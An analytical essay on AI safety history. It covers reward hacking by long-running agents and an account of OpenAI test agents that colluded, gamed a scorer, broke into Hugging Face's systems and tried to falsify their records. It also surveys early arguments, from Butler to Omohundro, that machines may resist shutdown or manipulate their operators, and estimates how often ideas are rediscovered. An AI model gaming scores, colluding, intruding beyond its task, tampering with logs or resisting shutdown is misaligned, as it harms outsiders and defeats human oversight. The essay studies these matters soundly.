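Cheating by agents on long tasks has become common. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR report, reports cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that require eight hours or more. This doesn't isolate the effect of capability either, because only capable systems can finish such tasks, and the tasks are harder to specify and score than short ones. Together, the results show that optimizing a fixed, flawed measure hard enough does harm. Whether more capable systems do more harm depends on how fast the measures improve.

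### When does repair stop working?

In the evolutionary experiments, repeated patching eventually solved every problem. Anyone who argues that patching will stop working has to say which part of the process will fail.

In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a human who sees the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the robot's objective or switch the robot off. These powers alone don't guarantee improvement, because a wasteful robot could gain a tiny amount of score by destroying a great deal of an attribute that its objective omits, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Regular updates do guarantee improvement if the robot gives up only as much of the omitted attributes as it needs and the human always bases the new objective on the attributes that matter most at that moment. The robot also must not change the world too quickly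 for people to react, and it must leave them able to change its objective.

In the social network example, a designer who checks after the robot has added two units of revenue can stop it at the second row of the table, where utility is 8. If the designer first checks after five units, the same robot with the same objective has reached the fourth row, where utility is 1.88.

Calculations by Gao and colleagues also support repair. If developers periodically collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, the predicted true score rises logarithmically with the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount. This assumes that every round works as well as the first. It also assumes that raters' choices reflect what they want, since new ratings cannot correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

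People can only repair a fault they notice. Pan and colleagues built several automatic detectors that compared each agent with a smaller one that people had checked. Each detector had at least one task on which it told good agents from bad ones less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. No detector failed on every task, and Pan and colleagues proposed them as a starting point.

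The distinction also depends on telling whether a repair has worked, and experiments on language models give mixed evidence on this. Anthropic's remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This worked again in *Shallow Beliefs*, where misbehaviour scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. The same experiment also tried to convey the idea by training a model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour.

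Training on the documents made the model express the belief significantly more often than the original model did, even when questioners argued against it, but did not protect it from the wider misbehaviour. A developer who had tested only the model's stated belief would have concluded that the repair worked. The study is encouraging for engineering because a remedy that took little effort held up in a second experiment, and a direct test of behaviour revealed that another had failed. It is also a reason to doubt any repair that developers have judged by what a model says about itself.

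### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents.

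OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of computer security tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer record a pass. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that they had found a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they got improperly. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

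METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents anticipated, so their first cheat would have passed. This was specification gaming much like the cases Sims and Ofria encountered, except that the search for a loophole extended into another company's computers.

The agents had enough information about what people wanted. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help with the shared effort to cheat, and they tended to help one another in general. METR counted 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. On LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that refused to take part and described the activity as malicious.

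People were slow to react. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, but according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI reportedly didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face described it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so this behavior could have been noticed two months before the attack.

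Some agents also worked on falsifying the records people would need for a repair. At least 20 percent of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 percent did so in small tests. In every case METR saw, the tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. But a false record misleads anyone who reads it, and the investigators depended on these records. There were so many records that METR had AI models read most of them, and the models missed some of the tampering.

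Still, people did stop the attack, though late. A large share of the agents reached the end of their runs on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had tried hard to delete past entries from their records but had not found a way.

### Could the harm be vast?

No experiment can safely show that a system would do irreversible harm on a vast scale, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how much the system can reach, whether people can undo what it does, and whether it would go further if it could. The corresponding condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem cannot show whether human safety is such an attribute for any real system.

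People interpreted the July attack very differently. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called the systems "rogue" agents, while OpenAI said they had remained focused on completing the benchmark. Both could be right about the facts. Agents that care only about a test score are less alarming than agents that are hostile to people, but the arguments about wireheading apply even without hostility. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

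### The case for ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the catastrophic view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to depend on how people adopt it. According to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it, which gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to intervene. Velikov adds in a summary of the essay that safety-critical fields adopt new AI methods decades after they become technically possible. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

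A defender of this view can accept most of the evidence so far. Aircraft and power stations also failed in related ways and could do more damage as they became larger. Engineers made them safer through testing, accident investigation and gradual introduction, without first needing a theory that ruled out every accident.

On this reading, the July attack had ordinary causes. The benchmark contained broken tasks, and the agents shared a system that let them see one another's activity. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release. Engineers know how to correct all of these problems. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days, but argues that they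 "do not make a rogue AI" and that what the models did is a separate question from what the surrounding system permitted.

Acting on the catastrophic reading can also do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures, based on the idea that superintelligent AI will be hard to control, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The attack on Hugging Face showed how a restriction can backfire. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company had to defend itself with Chinese models because the US government had made companies limit the cybersecurity abilities of the leading American models. More than 40 companies and other organizations then formed an alliance to share defensive tools, although Platformer regards it as mostly a lobbying effort.

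Treating a local failure as a catastrophic risk depends above all on a step nobody has observed, from a break-in that people stopped to harm they could not stop. Engineers can use real failures to correct their forecasts every few months, but they can't easily do this for forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

The attack challenges one part of this view, because the harm reached another company even though OpenAI had not released the main model. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that does damage during its developer's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that testing is a kind of deployment, and that governments can regulate it as they regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. That is a reasonable answer, but the important safeguards would then depend on a few companies rather than society at large, and fewer people would be able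 to notice a mistake.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes two further assumptions. One is that people can keep AI under control without making sure its goals match theirs. The other is that they can label some dangers "speculative risk" and give them low priority. The July attack is some evidence against relying on control, since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents and failed. It is weaker evidence against setting speculative risks aside, because the harm was of a familiar kind.

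Part of the disagreement is about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and don't attach probabilities. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance can agree with them about the median and still think the risk justifies a great deal of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that nobody has a reliable way to tell 5 percent from 0.05 percent, and that policies with large and certain downsides shouldn't depend on the difference. They also recommend reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say their argument about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence, which could change as models improve.

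### What the July attack settled

The July 2026 attack showed that gaming an objective can harm outsiders, a problem the early researchers never had to face. In Lehman's simulated rooms, a gamed objective wasted some time and computation, but in the attack, agents pursuing a better test score harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The agents worked together, and METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same milestones alone. An engineer who tests each agent separately could miss what a thousand of them will do when they can communicate.

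The attack on Hugging Face did not show whether such failures worsen with capability. Nobody has reported giving weaker models the same broken tasks and the same shared system, so the attack might have resulted more from how OpenAI set up the test than from how capable the agents were. Weaker agents would probably not have got into Hugging Face, but that is evidence about how much harm an agent can do, with little bearing on how inclined it is to cheat.

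It is also not yet known whether the behaviour can be reliably corrected. METR's investigation did not cover how it arose in training, how to correct it, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that a fuller inquiry would have to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. Narayanan and Kapoor's position becomes stronger if investigators can trace the attack to a few training runs and correcting those removes the behaviour in later, more capable models. It becomes weaker if the behaviour returns in a form that the corrections did not cover.

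The possibility of vast harm depends most on whether the agents would have done anything worse under different circumstances, which METR did not examine. In July, their search for information about the scorer went no further than a break-in. The records could have been the same whether or not the agents would have gone further.

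## Was the catastrophic risk itself recognized more than once?

A programmer can discover a gamed objective by accident, as Sims did, but warnings about the end of human control had to come from argument, because nobody could observe it and write it up afterwards. People have published such arguments since 1863, and on a quick count the catastrophic risk looks like the most often recognized AI safety problem.

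How many times the risk was recognized depends on what a warning must contain to count. The modern argument has four parts: machines will surpass people, they may pursue goals that differ from what people want, people may be unable to intervene, and researchers should therefore work on the problem beforehand. Most early warnings contain only some of these parts.

### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machines and evolution in the 19th century, he published a dialogue about the theory in a Christchurch newspaper in 1862. The next year he sent the paper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it he treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive forms of mechanical life and asked how their descendants would develop. Muehlhauser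 (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes Butler's prediction that "we shall find ourselves the inferior race" and his call for people to destroy every machine.

Butler's machines replace people as a fitter species would, not because anyone gave them a faulty goal, and he thought they would treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs. It is also hard to tell how seriously he meant this. A companion piece reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) treats machines as extra limbs for the human body, and its title, "Lucubratio Ebria", means something like "drunken musings".

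Alan Turing discussed the subject in two talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, published only after his death, he expected thinking machines to overtake "our feeble powers" quickly and at some stage to take control. He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked his letter. In the other talk, a radio broadcast quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. The blow to human pride seems to have interested him more than the physical danger. He didn't discuss badly chosen goals or propose any work on safeguards.

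### Wiener's bottles and Samuel's genie

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had a far more complete argument. He first answered people who dismissed Butler by saying that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't been put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that chose moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, then adjusted the weights to fit its record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer, who still knew the rules for learning but no longer had much idea why the program chose one move over another.

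Wiener accepted that people might always be able to understand a machine eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He compared an operator who has a working off switch but no information about when to use it to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

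Wiener's four-page article covered gamed objectives, failed oversight and national destruction 56 years before *Concrete Problems*. He closed by asking scientists to use their full imagination to examine where new powers might lead, but he didn't set out a research programme or say who should study what.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known learning program for checkers, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). This doesn't answer Wiener very well, because the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Samuel also passed quickly over the subsidiary intentions, to which later writers attributed most of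 the danger. But he knew better than almost anyone how little these programs could do, and his own could only play checkers.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". He also wrote in 1981 that Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in 1952, because Wiener thought they would stay far simpler than brains. Wiener had voiced some concerns before 1952, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, so his views did not change completely in 1960. Still, learning programs seem to have done a good deal to persuade Wiener, though the same evidence did not persuade Samuel, who had built one.

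### Good and the association he wanted

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, in a 1959 report quoted by Muehlhauser. He wrote that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". According to Good's own notes, the report dates from June 1959, six months before Wiener gave the lecture behind his article. Of the early warnings, these two come closest to a case of independent discovery. Their independence is uncertain, though, because Wiener had been retelling fables about literal-minded wishes since the early 1950s, in a popular book that Good could easily have read.

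Good was mostly optimistic for the next few years. Good (1962) suggested in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one like the baby Newton, which would be asked to design its successor. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, and he thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to connect to each other. To the objection that a machine can't be properly motivated because it feels no pleasure or pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated. The same reply could also have been made to Samuel.

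Good opened his famous 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He mentioned the danger there only as a condition. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's 58 pages, and much of the rest is about meaning, information retrieval and groups of brain cells, so the paper fails Patinkin's test as a warning.

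Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, came much closer to the modern argument. Some people had suggested being ready to cut the power, and Good explained why that might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. It could then replace them with robots and have objectors ridiculed, and later imprisoned or executed. Good therefore argued that people had to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

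All four parts are now present, with a deadline. Nobody seems to have founded the association, and no article seems to have cited the paper for its argument about such machines until 2012. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in the opening of his 1965 paper should probably be "extinction".

### Vinge and Omohundro

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had read Good's 1965 paper when he wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. He complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Good had pursued them in a 1970 paper, but Vinge didn't cite that paper, so he worked out for himself why people couldn't keep such a machine confined.

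Vinge thought human extinction was possible. He argued that confining a machine that thinks much faster than people would not work, and he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. In ten years, which would feel like about five minutes to the captors, the prisoner could surely devise some helpful advice that would also set him free. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build machines without them.

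Vinge said little about goals that go wrong, however. He proposed research on a different route to superhuman intelligence, in which computers extend human abilities, for instance in human-computer teams at chess tournaments. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer but admitted that he was no longer sure. In the same list of proposals, he praised Karl Sims's work on art made jointly by people and computers. The following year, Sims published his falling creatures, an example of a gamed objective. Neither paper connects gamed objectives to the risk of human extinction that Vinge warned about.

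In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro used the example of a robot built to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do any of this.

Suppose the robot gets one point for every game it plays, and its owner intends to switch it off after 100 games. If disabling the switch takes as long as playing 10 games and leaves time for 990, the robot scores 990 by resisting and 100 by cooperating. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal that takes time to achieve, so the machine doesn't have to want power or dislike people. Disabling the switch is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived from an aim the programmer specified.

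Omohundro's argument makes the claim of catastrophic risk more general than Wiener's fables did, because it gives a reason to expect the same behaviour from systems with quite different goals. But it assumes a machine that plans far ahead to maximize a score, and Turner's objection about what training produces applies here as it did to wireheading. Omohundro said careful design could counteract the drives, and he wanted researchers to work out how.

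### Six names and how many discoveries?

| Writer | Machines outstrip us | Misdirected goals | People can't intervene | Call for research | Earlier influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | No | Partly | No, for destroying machines | Darwin |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Butler |
| Good, 1959–70 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1970 | Yes, in 1970 | Turing, Samuel |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a general appeal | Butler |
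| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Barely | Yes | Partly | Good |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky, among others |

The six names fall into about two lines of descent, as the last column shows. One runs from Turing to Good to Vinge to Yudkowsky, who has written that he met the idea as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories. Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky in his acknowledgements. The other line is Wiener's, and both go back to Butler. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas grew gradually "as they passed from mind to mind". He adds that the extropians mailing list, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky tried out arguments in the 1990s, was an important later channel.

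Butler's influence explains the shared idea of machines taking over, but not the worry about their goals, which came from elsewhere. That worry appears in Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists. If Williamson, Wiener and Good each arrived at it separately, the problem with goals was recognized independently more than once, even though the takeover was not. However, all three could have drawn on folk tales about wishes, and Wiener did so openly.

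Wiener's line also seems to have had little influence on the community that later worked on the problem. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, describes the 1960 article's strong overlap with the site's themes as surprising. A reader who had learned those themes from Wiener wouldn't have been surprised. When a commenter asked Muehlhauser why anyone should bother with the history, he replied that he had hoped to find a good idea in the old papers that was new to him, but had found none. So by 2012 the community already had every idea its predecessors had thought of, including Good's neglected argument about the off switch. Some of these ideas had come down through Vinge and the mailing lists, and people had probably rediscovered others.

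On Merton's scale, Butler's letter is an adumbration and Turing's talks are an anticipation. Wiener's article and the papers by Vinge and Omohundro come very close to a full statement and make the danger their central message.

### Experts who were not persuaded

If knowing about the local failures naturally led people to recognize the catastrophic risk, experienced AI researchers should have recognized it first. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and its chairs published an interim report that August.

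The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely. It also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimize unexpected results. Some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could judge how likely one was. The panel was therefore willing to support some of the same research, for ordinary engineering reasons.

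One of its members was Oren Etzioni, who had called for safe software agents in *The First Law of Robotics* fifteen years earlier. In 2016 he surveyed fellows of the same society about when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5 percent put it more than 25 years away or said it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that experts didn't see a threat, but the question was about timing, and someone can expect a danger in 30 years and still want to start working on it now.

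Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, accepted that a machine's objectives can be wrong but denied that people would become unable to correct them. In a public exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. LeCun answered that only incompetent designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, or without a way to add new ones when it misbehaved. Samuel, Etzioni and LeCun all knew a great deal about how such systems fail, but this knowledge didn't lead any of them to expect a catastrophe.

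### Three who changed their minds

Russell gives his own account in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His mid-1990s textbook with Peter Norvig had a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but he writes that it gave no real answers. By 2013 he was telling audiences that success might be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. AI systems that year could do nothing very alarming, so they can't have been the main cause of his concern. Russell blames his field's definition of its task as building machines that optimize fixed objectives, and he quotes Wiener's sentence about purposes in support. He had certainly met the safety literature, because the textbook's third edition, published several years earlier, discusses both Omohundro's chess program and Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. It is impossible to say how much of his view came from that reading and how much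 from his own thinking about objectives.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, told reporters when he left Google in 2023 that his views had changed suddenly. In 2015 he had told the *New Yorker* that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and had come to suspect that digital computers were better. Large language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person. Many copies of a model could also learn different things at the same time and share everything they learned, which people can't do.

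Hinton concluded from the systems that machines would surpass people sooner than he had thought. The systems gave him much less evidence about what goals those machines would have, and he has relied there on the argument that control is useful for almost any goal. That argument is essentially Omohundro's, and safety researchers had been repeating it for fifteen years.

Bengio's account gives the clearest order of events. He has said that he knew the arguments and had read Russell's book, but didn't take them seriously enough until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Before then, he had thought human-level AI was at least decades away; afterward, he thought it could take only a few years or a couple of decades. He also admitted to a psychological obstacle, which is that researchers want to feel that their work is good for society. Such recollections deserve some caution, but this one is more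 credible because it reflects badly on his own judgment and because he had joined the 2019 exchange, where he asked LeCun to respond to one of Russell's points.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are not good examples of people who discovered the risk independently of the safety community. Hinton and Bengio acted on an argument that was already in circulation, and only after capable AI systems existed. Russell acted on it earlier, with less evidence.

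### A warning with few takers

People repeated the warning for nearly a century and a half before it led to sustained research. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni called for research on the safety of everyday software agents, but few people took it up. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was probably the first organization to work continuously on catastrophic risk from AI.

One reading is that the idea was available to anyone. Burck (1964) could open *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster because readers already knew the fear. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener told the large audience of U.S. News & World Report that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand. On this reading, the world lacked machines worth studying, and another statement of the problem before they existed would have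 added very little. Bad forecasts can't have helped. In a magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Good's predicted date of 1978 had already passed when Samuel, in 1981, called Wiener's fears unjustified.

The other reading is that the idea lay unused until a few people decided to work on it. Good had published the argument, named a date and proposed an institution, but nothing came of it for thirty years. A shortage of suitable machines doesn't fully explain the delay, because the people who began in 2000 had none either. They worked on theory, which someone could have done in 1970, although Good would have had a smaller field to recruit from and no internet to help him find the few people who were interested.

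The evidence supports the first reading for the idea of machines taking over, which Butler's successors kept in circulation with little effort, and the second for the detailed argument about goals and off switches. So few people developed that argument that even Vinge, who admired Good, missed Good's fullest statement of it.

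## Would someone else have stated the problem, and how much later?

Vinge's argument that people couldn't contain a much cleverer machine came 23 years after Good's. The value of stating a problem early depends on whether gaps that long are normal.

Lists of famous discoveries made independently by more than one person can't settle this question, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Some researchers have since tried to count both kinds. The economist Matt Clancy compares their results in *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun) and concludes that duplication is fairly common for ideas that people can see will be important, but not for other ideas.

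### How often do two people find the same thing?

The oldest count relies on scientists' memories. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists for what became *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60 percent said that another scientist had at least once published a discovery before they could. Only 1.2 percent said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were half finished on average, and so estimates that each project has about a 2.5 percent risk of being scooped.

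The career figure is much higher but compatible with this, because a scientist who does 40 projects, each with a 2.5 percent risk, has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of losing at least one to a rival. Hagstrom's respondents also had to decide for themselves whether a rival's discovery was the same as theirs. Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation show that this is hard to judge.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records instead of memories. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a shared database, before publication. The database usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper appears. If two teams upload the same structure while both entries are still hidden, neither can have copied the other's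 entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. Clancy's figure of 2.9 percent comes from their 2020 draft, and it counts proteins instead of projects.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. Their average answer was 27 percent, but the actual rate in the database was about 3 percent. Merton treated scientists' anxiety about priority as a sign that rivals are usually close behind. At least in this field, that anxiety is a poor guide to how many rivals there are.

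A study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues is a closer comparison for problem statements, because it mostly tracks concepts borrowed from other fields. They looked for technical words that entered the field's papers between 2007 and 2011 and reappeared in later years. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is a more plausible rate of independent introduction.

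Two other methods give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited side by side in the same brackets, as people do when two papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a medical database, or about 0.04 percent. But his method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. If one paper in ten meets these conditions, the rate among those papers is about 0.4 percent, and if one in a hundred does, it is nearly 4 percent. Nobody seems to know which is closer, so Bikard's pairs are more useful for studying twin discoveries than for counting them.

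Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else applied first. When two applications claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an interference case to decide who had priority. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares that number with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 percent. This probably understates how many people could have made the same invention, since inventors have good reason to search existing patents and drop projects that someone else has already finished. From rejected applications, Clancy estimates that other people reinvent at most about 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade, although he doesn't put much weight on that number.

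Wars and closed borders offer a different kind of evidence because they keep researchers from hearing about each other's discoveries. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that after the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If most ideas would soon have occurred to someone else anyway, scientists on both sides should have kept finding much the same things. In an anecdote from the Cold War, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He then learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

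### Twenty years or ten?

Let p be the rediscovery rate, the yearly probability that someone else would state an idea if its first author had not. If p stays the same, the chance that nobody has stated the idea after T years is

(1 − p)^T

Clancy calculates this over 20 years, using 2 to 3 percent for an ordinary paper and 10 percent for an important one. Clancy chose the 10 percent as an illustration and did not measure it.

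| Yearly rediscovery rate | Nobody after 20 years | Nobody after 10 years | Even odds of a restatement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 82% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 74% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 35% | 7 years |

The 10-year column matters because a problem statement is useful only if it leaves time to act. If a hazard will arrive in 20 years and a remedy takes ten years to develop, a second statement must come by year 10 to replace the first. For an idea with a 10 percent chance of being independently stated each year, the chance that no replacement comes in time is 35 percent, compared with 12 percent if the full 20 years were available.

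Even a replacement that meets the deadline delays the work. If each restatement arrives at the end of a year, people would lose an average of

[1 − (1 − p)^10] / p

of the ten years in which they could have started. With p at 10 percent, that is 6.5 years, and with p at 2 percent, it is 9.1. So an idea that someone else would very probably have stated can still be worth stating early, provided that people use the extra time.

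The largest uncertainty is in p, because it depends on the period the risk covers. Hill and Stein's 3 percent is the risk over the few months between submission and publication, whereas Clancy treats a similar figure as the risk over a year. If the gap is four months and rivals finish at a steady rate, the yearly rate is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 percent. The chance that nobody else finds the structure in 20 years then falls from 54 to 16 percent. Clancy also considers a project that takes two years, which puts that chance at between 74 and 82 percent. The 9 percent may be too high for later years, because a new technique can prompt several teams to start at once and leave few rivals afterwards.

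The rate can change for other reasons too. As Clancy notes, a missed discovery may become easier to make as people fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as they lose interest in the subject. Suppose the rate is 2 percent a year for ten years and 10 percent a year for the next ten. The chance that nobody states the idea is 82 percent over the first ten years and 28 percent over all 20. The late rise in interest doesn't help anyone who needed the warning in the first ten years.

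All these counts also concern results, not problem statements. A protein has one correct structure, and rival teams know which protein they are working on. Hill and Stein warn that other fields may differ. Someone who states a problem, by contrast, first has to notice that there is one, and can describe it narrowly or broadly. Stating a problem may take much less work than solving it, which would raise the rediscovery rate. But fewer people may be looking for new problems, because universities and journals mostly reward results, which would lower it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people independently state the same problem, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide.

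### Important beforehand or only in hindsight

Clancy's claim that the rate is higher for important ideas has better support than the exact figure of 10 percent. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competition. They measured potential by using facts available before a project began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans, to predict how many citations a structure would receive. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams solved independently also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17.

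Clancy infers that the main advances in science would happen even without a particular discoverer, but many of the details would not. He thinks discovery depends most on individuals when an idea is "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people work on such ideas, so if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else succeeds.

Averaging the rediscovery rates of easy-to-find and hard-to-find ideas makes rediscovery look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of all ideas have a yearly rediscovery rate of 10 percent and the other half 1 percent. After 20 years, 12 percent of the easy-to-find ideas and 82 percent of the hard-to-find ones have still not been rediscovered, or 47 percent overall. Applying the average rate of 5.5 percent to every idea would predict only 32 percent. About seven in eight of the ideas not yet rediscovered are hard to find, so when an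 idea goes a long time without being rediscovered, that is evidence that few people were close to it.

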